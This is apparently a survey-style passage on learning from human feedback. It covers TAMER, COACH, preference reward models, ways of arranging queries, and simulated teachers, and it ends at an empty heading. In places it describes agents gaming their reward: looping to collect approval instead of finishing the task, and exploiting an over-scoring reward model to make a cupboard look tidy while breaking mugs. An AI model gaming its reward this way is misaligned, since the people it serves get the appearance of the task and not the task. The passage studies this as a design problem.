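Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, describe a "positive circuits" problem, in which an agent can collect more reward by repeating a loop of behaviour than by reaching its goal. The problem arises easily because people tend to reward more than they punish. Knox and Stone took reward models that 19 people had trained in Mountain Car and had an algorithm maximise each one under different discount factors. At γ = 1, all 19 models produced the worst possible score, meaning the car never reached the hilltop in its 400 steps. At γ = 0.99, 18 of the 19 still produced that score. Yet every model predicted more approval per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0, so the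 algorithm was succeeding at maximising predicted approval even though the car failed the task.

Those 19 people had trained agents that ignored future rewards, so they might have given different feedback to agents that looked further ahead. Knox and Stone raised this doubt and ran a second experiment in which people trained agents that already used the discount factor under test. The results also favoured short horizons.

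For years, designers of systems that learn from people had discounted future reward steeply without remarking on it. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) reports that these earlier systems mostly used discount factors between 0.7 and 0.9, while factors below 0.9 are rare when the reward comes from a program. One system used 0.99, but its steps lasted 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for only 13% of its value.

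A moderate discount factor helps only up to a point. At γ = 0.95 the loop is worth 10, the same as a goal one step away, and at γ = 0.9 it is worth 5. But discounting also lowers the value of distant goals. If the robot has to take seven unrewarded steps before the one that earns 10, the goal is worth 10 × 0.9⁷, or about 4.8, which is less than the loop's 5.

### TAMER

TAMER, the framework that Li and colleagues used in their work on engagement, goes all the way to γ = 0. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, describe an agent that learns Ĥ(s, a) from a trainer's presses and then takes

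the action a with the largest Ĥ(s, a).

At the cupboard door, the robot predicts a score of 10 for putting the mug away and 0 for turning back, so it puts the mug away. Because it never adds up future approval, no loop can reach a total of 50. It can still walk in circles if every step of the circle has the highest score at that point, but the owner can break the circle by marking down a single step.

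Knox and Stone assume that the owner has already considered a step's later effects, so they treat her press as a label for that step. Learning from labels is supervised learning, which is generally easier than reinforcement learning. The robot also doesn't need to experiment at random, because if it does something she dislikes, she lowers that action's score until another action scores higher, and the robot tries that one.

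A robot trained with TAMER learns what to do at each point, but not the goal its actions serve. An agent that maximizes long-term reward can learn from a very simple signal, such as −1 for every step until the mug is in the cupboard. It can find the shortest route, including one the owner hadn't thought of, and work out a detour if somebody leaves a chair in the way. The TAMER robot has only the owner's past approval of the usual route, so when the chair appears, she has to come back and teach it the way round.

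*Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* describes a partial remedy, which is to make simple tasks continuous so that the agent can keep collecting reward after it reaches the goal. In the kitchen, another mug would appear after each delivery. If a delivery takes five steps and brings a reward of 10, the robot averages 2 per step by delivering and 0.5 by loitering. At γ = 0.99, the total discounted reward is roughly 200 for delivering and 50 for loitering. With this change, a far-sighted version of TAMER called VI-TAMER learned successfully from people in several studies. But VI-TAMER updates its estimates for every state at once, which is practical only in small tasks. When the researchers concentrated the updates on states near the agent, as a larger task would require, generous feedback caused problems again.

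#### Which action earned the press?

A trainer needs a moment to react. In Tetris, where TAMER made less than one move per second, people could easily judge single moves. In Mountain Car the agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, and by the time someone pressed a key the car had done something else. Knox and Stone's solution is to share the press among recent actions. They choose a probability density f(x) for the delay x between an action and the response to it. An action that lasted from t₂ seconds before the press to t₁ seconds before it gets the credit

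c = ∫ f(x) dx, taken from t₁ to t₂,

which is the probability that the trainer meant that action. The credits add up to 1.

The Mountain Car agent treats every feedback delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds as equally likely. If a press arrives just as an action ends, that action gets no credit because it began only 0.15 seconds earlier. The previous action began 0.3 seconds before the press and ended 0.15 seconds before it. It overlaps the 0.4-second window by 0.1 seconds, so it gets a quarter of the credit. The two actions before that get three eighths each. The agent blends the features of these actions in the same proportions and predicts the feedback for the blend. If it predicts 0.2 and the press is +1, the error is 0.8, and the agent adjusts its model in proportion to that error.

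Nine people trained Tetris agents this way. By their third game, the agents cleared an average of 66 lines, while the learning algorithms most like TAMER needed a hundred games or more to reach 30 to 50. Algorithms of another type cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games. Most trainers gave no more feedback after the fifth game because, they said, they did not think they could train the agent to play any better. Elsewhere, Knox and Stone write that trainers usually stopped once performance was satisfactory. That is a different reason, since a trainer who wanted 200 lines could also have stopped after seeing no further progress. The agent's simple linear model may well have been at its limit.

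#### Deep TAMER

Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017), in *Deep TAMER*, replaced the linear model with a neural network so that an agent could learn from the screen of an Atari bowling game. The network has to cope with 51,200 pixel values at a time, far too many to make sense of from a few presses. The researchers therefore trained part of it in advance, without any human feedback, to compress each pair of screens into 100 numbers. They then fitted the rest to people's feedback h by minimising

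w × [Ĥ(s, a) − h]²,

where w is the probability that the feedback referred to that action, now with a window of 0.2 to 4 seconds. The agent also stored every press and kept relearning from the store. It made an update from stored feedback every 10 steps, although a new press came only about every 25.

Nine people each trained an agent for 15 minutes after a ten-minute practice session. All nine agents bowled at least as well as their trainers, and six bowled better. The original TAMER and two leading reinforcement-learning algorithms of the day learned nothing useful from the same images in the same time. But the 15 minutes of training took roughly 1,000 feedback presses, or about one per second. An owner might give that much feedback once for a game, but she is unlikely to do so every time she buys a new piece of crockery.

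### COACH

TAMER needs the trainer's judgement of an action to stay fairly stable, but Knox and Stone doubted that it would. In *TAMER* (2008), they noted that animal trainers reward successive approximations of the behaviour they want, raising their standards as the animal improves, so they gave recent feedback more influence on the model.

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested whether people's feedback depends on how well the learner already behaves. They asked workers on Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square quickly without stepping on green ones. They told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this and showed examples of all three. The dog then walked the course three times, and the participant rated every step on a slider from −50 (a mild electric shock)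 to 50 (praise and treats), with "do nothing" at zero.

The researchers scripted the dog's walks and varied only the first two. On the last walk, the dog always took the same "alright" route, which avoided the green squares but was longer than necessary. After two bad walks, participants' feedback on the first step of the last walk averaged 9.8, with a median of 24. Feedback on the same step averaged −18.3 after two alright walks and −10.8 after two good ones. People were judging whether the dog had improved, and TAMER cannot represent that.

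This is good evidence that the current policy affects whether people praise or punish. It is weaker evidence about whether they respond at all, because participants had to set the slider after every step. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that trainers in earlier studies often gave less feedback as training went on. This would happen if people judge improvement, since a good agent gives them fewer improvements to praise, but it would also happen if they were getting tired.

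#### Feedback as an estimate of advantage

Reinforcement learning has a quantity for "better than usual". Let Qᵖ(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following policy p, and Vᵖ(s) the expected return from following p all along. The *advantage* of the action is

Aᵖ(s, a) = Qᵖ(s, a) − Vᵖ(s).

Suppose the cupboard is worth 1 to the owner, the shelf 0.5 and the counter 0. While the robot nearly always uses the counter, V is close to 0 and the shelf has an advantage of about 0.5, so she praises it. Once the robot nearly always uses the cupboard, V is close to 1 and the shelf's advantage is about −0.5, so she objects to it. Her praise for the cupboard also fades as the robot uses it more. If the robot uses the cupboard half the time and the counter otherwise, V is 0.5 and the cupboard has an advantage of 0.5. That advantage falls to 0.1 when the robot uses the cupboard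 nine times in ten, and to 0 when it always does.

MacGlashan and colleagues' algorithm, *Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans* (COACH), takes each piece of feedback f as an estimate of the advantage and changes the policy directly:

Δθ = α × ∇π(s, a) × f ÷ π(s, a)

In this formula, θ stands for the adjustable numbers that determine the policy, π(s, a) for the probability that the policy picks action a in state s, and α for the size of the learning step. The gradient ∇π(s, a) is the direction of change in θ that makes the action more likely. Positive feedback moves θ in that direction, and negative feedback moves it the opposite way. Dividing by π(s, a) corrects for how often the trainer sees each action. If the robot uses the cupboard nine times in ten and the shelf once, a press about the shelf counts nine times as much as one about the cupboard, because the trainer sees the shelf used a ninth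 as often.

If the feedback equals the advantage, the algorithm converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve. MacGlashan and colleagues add that fading praise makes training less of a burden. The owner can stop praising what the robot has learned and focus on what it hasn't, and she never has to declare the training over.

COACH handles delay by applying feedback to the action a fixed number of steps earlier. It also keeps a record of older actions, called an *eligibility trace*, in which each action's weight is multiplied by λ at every step. The researchers used two such records on a small wheeled robot that made a decision every 33 milliseconds. With λ = 0.95, an action from one second ago has about a fifth of its original weight. With λ = 0.9999, it keeps almost all of its weight, so the trainer could reward a whole sequence by pressing a special +4 button.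 The fixed delay needs tuning for the task and trainers. The researchers set it to 0.2 seconds, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which combined COACH with neural networks, needed just over a second.

One of the researchers used COACH to teach the wheeled robot five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each. TAMER learned only the three that did not require combining simpler skills, and it kept forgetting. In one test, the trainer used many rapid presses to teach the robot to stay still when it saw a ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When shown both, the robot correctly stayed still, but it drove forward after the trainer rewarded it with a single press. The rapid presses had trained TAMER to predict a large reward for staying still, so a single +1 lowered that prediction below the one for driving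 forward. With COACH, any positive feedback makes the action more likely. However, the trainer knew how both algorithms worked and used strategies that suited COACH, so the test is better evidence of how COACH performs with an expert than with an ordinary owner.

In a separate comparison, where a program generated the feedback, the best algorithm depended on the kind of feedback given. When the program gave +1 for each correct step, TAMER did slightly better than COACH, while an ordinary reward-maximising algorithm went in loops instead of finishing. When the program gave the true advantage, COACH did best of the three, and 29% of TAMER's runs never improved.

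COACH's weakness is that trainers cannot observe an advantage directly. To report one, they would have to know how often the robot chooses each action and what each choice leads to, so in practice they guess from what they have watched. They may also praise any correct action, however often the robot has done it before. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) analysed COACH with three types of feedback, including advantage feedback, and found that it could end up with a suboptimal policy under each. They proved that a variant that learns episode by episode converges for all three.

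### Reward models from preferences

The remaining design does not ask for a score. The owner watches two short recordings of the robot, A and B, and picks the better one. A reward model r̂ predicts a reward for every step, and R̂(A) and R̂(B) are the totals for the two recordings. The *Bradley-Terry formula*, which statisticians have long used to rank competitors from the results of their matches, turns the totals into the probability that she picks A:

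P(A over B) = e^R̂(A) ÷ (e^R̂(A) + e^R̂(B))

Only the difference between the totals matters. If they are equal, the probability of choosing A is 0.5. If A is ahead by 1, it is 0.73, and if A is ahead by 3, it is 0.95. To fit the model, the designer adjusts r̂ to make people's choices as probable as possible, usually by minimising −ln P for each choice. When A is ahead by 1 and she picks it, this loss is 0.31. If she picks B, it is 1.31, and the correction to the model is nearly three times as large. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm then trains the policy on r̂.

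The formula assumes that a person has a stable scale of values and makes mistakes mainly when two recordings are close on that scale. Careless choices, like those Cai and Li describe, break this assumption and make a strong preference look weak.

Comparisons also don't determine the level of the reward. If the two recordings have the same number of steps, adding 0.5 to the predicted reward for every step raises both totals equally, so the owner's choices can't reveal the difference. But in a task that ends at a goal, the agent can again loop endlessly instead of finishing, and collect an extra 0.5 per step, which totals 50 at γ = 0.99. The designer has to set the level in some other way or use tasks that don't end.

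In 2017, Christiano and colleagues applied deep learning to this approach in Atari games and simulated robotics. Their agent asked people to compare examples of its behaviour while it was still learning. Warnell and colleagues, who published Deep TAMER the same year, point out that the method took on the order of 10 million simulator steps during the interaction, against a few thousand for Deep TAMER. A simulator can run those steps without the person, who only has to answer the questions. A physical robot can't practise that much to learn which behaviour a reward model favours, because its mistakes can damage real objects.

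Preferences have since become a standard way to train language models. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) attribute the popularity of preferences to this use and to how little effort they require, but see two drawbacks. Each choice between two recordings gives only one bit of information, so people have to make many choices. And someone who sees two bad recordings can't report that both are bad, and can say at most that they are equally good. Researchers have therefore begun to use graded feedback, including for language models.

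Kharyal and colleagues' method, R4, uses ratings such as bad (0), neutral (1) and good (2). It takes one recording from each class, ranks the three from 0 to 2 by predicted return, and penalises the mean squared difference between rank and rating. If the bad and neutral recordings are ranked in the wrong order, the penalty is [(1 − 0)² + (0 − 1)² + (2 − 2)²] ÷ 3 = 2/3. The method uses only the order of the ratings, so it doesn't fix how much better "good" is than "neutral".

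R4 also allows for the shifting standards that MacGlashan and colleagues found. Early in training, when almost everything the agent does is poor, raters can choose between several grades of bad behavior. As the agent improves, R4 merges these grades into one and adds new ones at the top. By design, it also requests ratings less and less often as training goes on.

### What silence does

The designs differ most in what they require of a person over time, and in what happens when she stops.

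| Design | What the person does | What happens when she says nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Raw feedback added to the reward | Reacts throughout, at a steady rate | The agent receives a smaller reward and may unlearn what she praised |
| TAMER | Watches closely and judges actions within seconds | The model keeps its last predictions |
| COACH | Watches, and comments when behaviour gets better or worse | The policy stays as it is |
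| Reward model from preferences | Compares batches of recordings when asked | The model stays the same, but the policy can go on changing |

Using raw feedback as the reward causes the most trouble when people stop giving it. Suppose a robot has learned to value the cupboard at 1 from its owner's praise alone, and moves a fifth of the way towards each new reward. Once she is satisfied, she stops giving praise. Each delivery now brings a reward of 0, and the value falls to 0.8, then to 0.64. After eight deliveries it is 0.17, so the robot wrongly switches to any other place that it values at 0.2. Cobot, a chat-room program that learned from its users' reactions, had similar difficulties; according to MacGlashan and colleagues, its developers reported problems with diminishing feedback. A learned model such as Ĥ prevents the decay by continuing to supply the praise the owner would have given.

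TAMER skips the update when there is no feedback because, as Knox and Stone explain, the trainer may not be paying attention or may have left, satisfied with the result. With COACH, zero is also the correct feedback for an action the agent has fully learned. Under both algorithms, the robot keeps its good habits when a satisfied owner stops giving feedback, but it also keeps its bad habits when she stops because she is tired or has given up.

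An algorithm can try to learn more from a trainer's silence. SABL, which MacGlashan and colleagues list as a forerunner of COACH, learns how often a particular trainer gives explicit praise and criticism. Suppose an owner praises 80% of good placements and criticises only 20% of bad ones, so she is silent after 20% of the good ones and 80% of the bad ones. If the robot initially gave a placement a 50% chance of being good, her silence lowers that estimate to 20%. If an owner mostly criticises, silence suggests instead that the placement was good. These inferences depend on the owner's habits staying the same. If the first owner gets tired and stops responding altogether, the robot will treat her silence as a sign of disapproval and abandon placements she liked.

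With a preference model, the policy may keep training long after people have stopped comparing its behaviour. It can learn behaviour that no one compared and that the model scores too highly, such as stacking mugs so tightly that the cupboard looks tidy but the handles break. Somebody has to notice the problem and supply new comparisons, and an owner who answered her questions weeks ago may not realise that the robot needs more of them.

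## How the exchange between person and agent is arranged

A learning rule such as TAMER or COACH specifies how an agent uses a person's feedback, such as a button press, but not who starts the exchange, how closely the person has to watch, or how the agent interprets a lack of response. Designers can combine most learning rules with any of several arrangements, and often use more than one arrangement at once.

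For example, a robot might carry crates of parts from a storeroom to a worker who assembles pumps. It has to learn which crates he wants on his bench, so he doesn't have to bend, and which he wants on the floor, so he has room to work.

| Design | Who starts | What the worker must attend to | What the robot can do with silence | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open channel | The worker, whenever he likes | Any delivery he might want to comment on | Learn nothing, or assume he agrees | He can see the robot, and mistakes are rare and obvious |
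| Prompts at fixed intervals | The robot, say after every tenth crate | The delivery it asks about | Record a missed answer and move on | The designer needs a fair sample of his opinions |
| Questions when uncertain | The robot, when it can't predict what he wants | The case in question | Use its best guess or the safer place | He is busy, and mistakes cost more than interruptions |
| Displays of progress or uncertainty | The robot shows something, and the worker decides whether to respond | A light or movement nearby | Pause, then go with its first choice | He works close by and can respond without stopping |
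| Stepping in to correct | The worker, when he sees a mistake | The robot's movements or their result | Count it as weak approval if he was watching | Moving a crate is easier than explaining where it goes |
| Signals from ordinary behaviour | Nobody, because sensors run all the time | Nothing extra | Treat the lack of a reaction as weak evidence | His hands are full, and he has agreed to the sensors |
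| Feedback budget | Either of them, until the limit | The robot's behaviour or questions, until the limit | Carry on alone once the budget has gone | His time is expensive and the task rarely changes |

### Leaving it to the worker

The simplest arrangement is a pair of thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that the worker can press at any time. Metz and colleagues point out that this takes more attention than answering a question, because the worker has to find the moments worth commenting on. They also hypothesize that people who choose when to give feedback will feel better able to say what they mean.

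Feedback that people volunteer is a skewed sample. Suppose the robot places 90 of 100 crates well, and the worker complains about eight of the ten bad placements but praises only two of the good ones. Eight of his ten responses are negative, although 90% of the placements were good. If the robot had chosen which placements to ask about, it could correct for how it chose them. When the worker chooses, the robot has to estimate when he tends to respond as well as what he wants. Metz and colleagues recommend considering how often a person uses an optional button, since someone who rarely presses it probably feels strongly when he does.

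The worker can also correct the robot by lifting a crate from the floor to the bench. Metz and colleagues class a correction as relative feedback, because it shows that the new place is better than the old one but not by how much. They add that pushing the robot or its load can be far more efficient than using a screen for many physical tasks. But the robot has to infer why the worker moved the crate. If the worker only wanted to sweep the floor, the robot would be wrong to put every similar crate on the bench.

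Corrections have an advantage over ratings when a worker no longer believes the robot can learn. He has no reason to press a rating button if he thinks it changes nothing, but he will still move a crate that is in his way, and the robot gets information from that. Steady corrections are therefore poor evidence that he thinks his feedback affects the robot.

### Prompts at fixed intervals

If the robot asks the person for a rating after every tenth crate, it gets a more balanced sample, provided they answer. It can also record unanswered requests, so the designer can track the share the person answers.

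The designer has to decide how often the agent asks for feedback and how long it waits for an answer. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi describe an extreme case in which the agent pauses at every step to give the user time to respond. That may be tolerable in a short experiment, but a worker waiting for parts from a robot would soon grow impatient. They also report that less avid users need longer to decide on their feedback, so a short time limit can stop people from answering even when they are willing.

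Under a fixed schedule, the worker has to answer the same number of questions however much the robot has learned. In the first week, most of the questions may be about placements the robot gets wrong, but by the fourth, nearly all of them may be about placements it gets right.

### Choosing what to ask

An agent that asks only when it needs help has to rank its possible questions. Suppose the worker has a cut-off weight: crates at or above it go on the bench, and lighter ones go on the floor. Each crate weighs a whole number of kilograms from 1 to 15. The robot considers 16 cut-offs equally likely, from 1 kg (everything goes on the bench) to 16 kg (everything goes on the floor).

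*Uncertainty sampling* selects the question whose answer the agent is least able to predict. Only one of the 16 cut-offs puts a 1 kg crate on the bench, so the robot is 94% sure where that crate goes. Eight of the 16 put an 8 kg crate on the bench, so the robot is only 50% sure where that one goes and asks about it.

*Expected information gain* measures how much an answer should reduce the agent's uncertainty about what the person wants. The usual measure of uncertainty is *entropy*,

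H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where p is the probability of each possibility and the sum runs over all of them. For 16 equally likely cut-offs, H is log₂ 16 = 4 bits. Whatever the worker says about the 8 kg crate, eight cut-offs remain, which is 3 bits, so the question gains 1 bit. If the robot asks about the 1 kg crate instead, there is a 15/16 chance that 15 cut-offs remain (3.91 bits) and a 1/16 chance that only one does (0 bits). The expected entropy afterwards is 3.66 bits, a gain of only 0.34. By halving the possibilities each time, the robot finds the cut-off in four questions. Working upwards from the lightest crate could take 15.

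The two methods agree here because the worker's answers are reliable. They can disagree when he is unsure himself, as another way of writing the gain makes clear:

gain = H(answer) − average H(answer, if the agent knew what he wanted)

The first term measures how unpredictable the worker's answer is to the robot. The second measures how much of that unpredictability comes from the worker, who may hesitate, misread the question or not care. Uncertainty sampling uses only the first term.

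Suppose three answers have narrowed the cut-off to 11 or 12 kg, and the robot could now ask whether an 11 kg crate belongs on the bench. Both answers are equally likely, so the first term is 1 bit. But the worker barely notices the difference at that weight. If his answer matches his real cut-off only 60% of the time, the second term is 0.97 bits, and the question gains just 0.03 bits. The robot could instead ask whether he wants labels to face him, which it already considers 80% likely. The first term is then only 0.72 bits, but his answer is reliable, so the second term is zero and the question gains all 0.72 bits. Uncertainty sampling would choose the crate question, and expected information gain would choose the label question.

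An agent that assumes reliable answers will therefore tend to ask harder and harder questions. Each answer settles the easy cases and leaves the borderline ones, where the options look almost the same to the person. The robot rates its question about the 11 kg crate as highly as its first question, about the 8 kg crate, although the worker finds the 11 kg question much harder. He also has the least to gain from answering it, since he hardly minds where an 11 kg crate goes. Information gain measures only what the agent learns, so to decide whether a question is worth asking, the agent must also compare benefit and burden, as in REVOIR.

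The same difficulty arises when people compare recordings of behaviour. Metz and colleagues describe *distinguishability queries*, which also show how easily people can tell two recordings apart. The agent can then give more weight to clear comparisons and select more pairs like them.

A robot in a real workshop can't list every rule the worker might have in mind. Metz and colleagues mention a common substitute, training several reward models and asking the worker about cases on which they disagree. But if the models all share a mistake, they will agree, and the robot could block a fire exit without ever asking. The worker therefore also needs a way to give feedback without being asked. The robot needs a rule for unanswered questions too, because its uncertainty doesn't change when the worker ignores one, and it would otherwise select the same question again.

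### Showing doubt and progress

An agent can show that it is unsure without asking a question. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi describe an agent that Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal built for a simulated kitchen. It looks at the object it is considering using. When several actions seem equally promising, it looks from one object to another, which signals indecision and gives the trainer time to step in. The crate robot could similarly turn its camera from the bench to the floor before putting a crate down. The worker can say "bench" if he happens to be looking, or otherwise carry on with his pump.

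A display can also show people that their feedback has had an effect, which matters if they suspect it is futile. After negative feedback, the kitchen agent tried to undo its last action. If a crate robot likewise picked the crate up again immediately, the worker would see that his press had had an effect, but he would have to wait for the next delivery to find out whether the robot had learned anything lasting.

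Arzate Cruz and Igarashi describe HIGHLIGHTS, an algorithm that makes short summaries of an agent's behaviour from its most important moments, so a person can judge a robot's progress without watching a whole shift of deliveries. It measures a state's importance by the difference between the highest and lowest expected returns of the actions available there. In an empty corridor, the robot's best action might be worth 10 and its worst 9, a difference of 1. At the edge of the bench, the best might be worth 10 and the worst, dropping the crate, −30, a difference of 40, so the summary would show the bench. The agent calculates these returns itself, so the summary may leave out an important moment if those calculations are wrong.

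### Reading ordinary behaviour

A camera could read the worker's reactions as he works, so he never has to press anything. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi describe a robot in a maze-like environment learning from a person's facial expressions. Human feedback can be imprecise and intermittent, so the robot's designers had to build in ways to handle both problems.

Suppose 80 of 100 placements are good, and the worker frowns after 30% of the bad ones and 10% of the good ones, because pumps annoy him too. He then frowns at six bad placements and eight good ones, so more than half of his frowns are false alarms. The absence of a frown isn't much help either, since 14 of the 86 placements without one are bad, or 16%, compared with 20% overall. The robot can learn from such signals only by averaging over many deliveries.

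These signals also hide a loss of interest. The camera keeps recording expressions after the worker has stopped caring what the robot learns, so the amount of data doesn't fall.

Effortless feedback also raises a problem of consent. Tsiakas and Murray-Rust (2024), in *Unpacking Human-AI interactions*, analyse a robot that learns to recognise emotions from people's walks and facial heat. It asks a person to pick an emotion from a list and then walk towards the robot. It then retrains itself on the results without making the person aware that they are helping to train it.

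### Working within a budget

A feedback budget limits how much help the agent may use. The robot might get 20 questions and then have to rely on what it has learned. This protects the worker's time, but a robot that asks whenever it is unsure could use all 20 on the first morning, when it is unsure about everything, and have none left if crates of glass arrived that afternoon. A designer could ration the questions with the importance measure from HIGHLIGHTS, so that the robot asks only when it is unsure and a wrong choice would have serious consequences.

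In a system by Ofra Amir and colleagues that Arzate Cruz and Igarashi discuss, the learner and the teacher jointly decide when the teacher helps. The learner asks for attention when it estimates that it needs help, and the teacher then checks the learner's situation and decides whether to help. The learner performed well while using less of the teacher's attention, but the teacher was another program.

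Once the budget is used up, the worker's feedback stops because of the designer's limit, so no one can tell from his silence whether he is satisfied, tired or annoyed. If he later moves his bench, the robot won't get that information unless he can still correct it. Limiting the robot's questions but leaving the buttons on avoids this problem.

### Frameworks for choosing a design

*A Survey of Collaborative Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2021) sorted 69 papers by how people give input, how the algorithm uses it and how the two sides work together. *A Design Trajectory Map of Human-AI Collaborative Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Li, 2024) extended the review to 134 papers and turned it into a sequence of design decisions. The designer first chooses a general pattern of collaboration, then the level of collaboration and the number of parties, the capabilities each party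 needs, the form of the feedback and finally the algorithm.

For the levels, both surveys draw on a framework that Kjeld Schmidt published in 1991, before anyone was building robots of this kind:

- At the *augmentative* level, one side makes up for the other's weaknesses. The worker tells the robot where the crates go because it can't work that out alone.
- At the *integrative* level, the two divide a task and share information. The robot brings the next crate while the worker assembles a pump, and each keeps the other informed of what is coming.
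- At the *debative* level, they disagree and argue their way to a decision. The robot proposes bringing four crates at a time to save trips, the worker objects that they will block the aisle, and each gives reasons.

The levels help a designer decide what the agent must be able to communicate. A button is enough for the augmentative example, but in a debate both sides need to explain themselves, share a goal and agree on how to judge the result. Li acknowledges that reinforcement-learning research has "scarcely studied" the debative level. The survey's main example is a debate between two programs with a human judge, so no person argues with an agent. The survey's classification table also lists the neural-network version of COACH as debative, although that algorithm only receives evaluations and has no way to dispute them.

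The map is more useful as a checklist than as a guide to which options will work, because it puts the decisions in order but gives few grounds for choosing between them. Li derived it from the literature and reports no trial in which designers used it.

In the 2021 survey, Li and colleagues say that explicit numerical feedback is likely to tire people, while implicit feedback through natural interaction could tire them less and keep them cooperating for longer. This claim needs particular caution because they, like Metz and colleagues, count natural language as implicit, and explaining where the crates should go may take the worker longer than pressing a button.

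Arzate Cruz and Igarashi advise designers to allow for delayed feedback, watch for fatigue, apply each piece of feedback to similar situations and make the agent's behaviour quick to evaluate. They also recommend finding out how well users know the task, how they prefer to teach and how serious a mistake would be. A trainee at the pump bench, for example, may be able to evaluate placements but not advise on them.

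Arzate Cruz and Igarashi drew these principles from selected papers in robotics, human-computer interaction and game AI published between 2010 and 2019, and they report no test of the principles. They also treat falling feedback too simply, discussing it under the heading of fatigue even though some of the studies they cite there found that feedback changed with the agent's behaviour. A designer who attributed the fall to fatigue might shorten the sessions of people who had simply finished teaching. They do propose a better basis for such decisions, a formal model of users that would help an agent ask at the right frequency, but they knew of no such model when they wrote.

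Arzate Cruz and Igarashi's survey and the 2024 survey both wrongly describe TAMER as learning from demonstrations, when Knox and Stone designed it to learn from a trainer's evaluations. Anyone choosing an algorithm from either survey should check the original paper.

Metz and colleagues' framework is the most useful for describing a piece of feedback precisely. A worker's thumbs-down for the last crate illustrates its nine dimensions. The worker is evaluating instead of instructing or describing. The feedback is explicit and unprompted. It applies to one crate without comparing it with another, to the whole placement instead of one feature, and to something the worker saw. It covers a single delivery, has only two possible values, and may be the robot's only source of reward.

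A designer can find alternatives by changing one answer at a time. If the robot asks for the press, the worker gives feedback when prompted rather than at any time. If the worker can comment on a feature, as in "keep the labels visible", one remark applies to every crate. The framework also lists seven qualities of good feedback, including ease and informativeness, which helps designers see where those qualities conflict.

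To build the framework, Metz and colleagues surveyed 141 papers, held discussions among four contributors and consulted six experts in an open session. They also built a prototype interface that combines several kinds of feedback. The prototype shows that designers can put the categories into practice, but not that the categories lead to better designs. The paper also mentions expert interviews as validation, but its account of the method describes only the open session.

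Metz and colleagues' framework is less useful for understanding continued participation. They suggest retention as an indirect sign that people find the feedback options expressive, but a worker may also stop because the robot has learned everything he wanted to teach it. They acknowledge that they don't cover changes over time or fully discuss how person and agent adapt to each other.

Tsiakas and Murray-Rust describe the exchange at a finer scale, as individual messages. Each message either *provides* or *requests* an input, an output or feedback. If the robot requests feedback on a placement and the worker provides a score, the two messages form a pattern for evaluative advice. If he instead replaces the robot's choice with another, the pattern is for informative advice.

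A designer can see exactly what would change by swapping one pattern for another. Tsiakas and Murray-Rust do this with the emotion-recognising robot. In the original design, the robot doesn't show its prediction, and asks for a label if the prediction differs from the emotion the person picked. In one alternative, it states its prediction and asks whether it is right. In another, the user, rather than the robot, starts the exchange by asking for the prediction, and can then change it. Each version needs a different interface, and possibly a different learning rule.

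They derived the notation by breaking down published systems, then checked it themselves against eight criteria, including consistency and ease of use. They found that it still lacked formal definitions of what messages mean, and they had yet to show that a computer could run it. They proposed workshops and usability studies with designers but had not yet held them. The notation also has no primitive for a request that nobody answers, so it would describe a robot whose worker replies to every question in the same way as one whose worker stopped replying weeks ago.

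## Tests with simulated teachers

Designers usually test a learning method on a simulated teacher, a program that stands in for the person, before trying it with real trainers. A simulated teacher answers at once and for as long as the experiment lasts, which makes it convenient for comparing algorithms. For the same reason, these tests can't show whether people would keep taking part.

### Why researchers simulate people

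People are slow at comparing clips. In *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muslimani and Taylor (2024) asked 16 participants to compare short clips of a simulated pole being swung upright. Each person took between an hour and an hour and a half to make 40 or 48 comparisons. In one experiment in *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) gave a simulated teacher a budget of 2,000 comparisons per run and did ten runs for each way of choosing the questions. At the pace of Muslimani and Taylor's participants, a person would need more than 40 hours to make the comparisons for a single run.

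Simulation also lets a researcher change a trainer's accuracy, availability or level of knowledge while holding the other two fixed, whereas in people all three vary together. *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) sets these three properties in its simulated trainers.

The last reason is that simulated teachers make an agent's performance easier to measure. Researchers cannot observe a person's reward function directly, so they cannot check an agent against it. With a simulated teacher, the researcher writes the reward function, hides it from the agent, and uses it both to answer the agent's questions and to score its performance.

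### Building the teacher

When the agent shows it two clips, the simplest simulated teacher adds up the hidden rewards in each and picks the clip with the higher total. Lee and colleagues consider this unrealistic, so their teacher can make errors. It chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula, with each clip's total multiplied by a number, β, that sets how reliably it picks the better clip. At β = 0 the teacher chooses at random, and as β grows it approaches perfect choice. A discount factor, γ, can also make earlier steps count for less, as if the teacher mainly remembered the end of the clip.

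For example, suppose each clip has three steps. In clip A, the robot does something worth 1 in the first step and nothing useful afterwards. In clip B, it does something worth 0.9 in the last step. The six teachers in *B-Pref* would respond as follows, with thresholds for ties and skipping chosen here for illustration.

| Teacher | Rule | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the higher total | A |
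| Stochastic | Uses the formula with β = 1 | A 52% of the time |
| Mistake | Gives the wrong answer one time in ten | A 90% of the time |
| Myopic | Uses γ = 0.9, so A is worth 0.81 | B |
| Equal | Declares a tie if the totals differ by less than 0.2 | Tie |
| Skip | Discards the question if both totals are below 1.5 | No answer |

Lee and colleagues tested two leading preference-based algorithms with these teachers. Both did fairly well when the answers were correct, but often did poorly with the stochastic teacher and the one that made mistakes. On a hard task with a four-legged robot, teachers that declared ties or skipped questions were more useful than the oracle.

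The Skip teacher is the only one of the six that ever skips a question, and whether it does depends only on the two clips, not on how many questions it has already been asked.

### DQN-TAMER and the trainer who leaves

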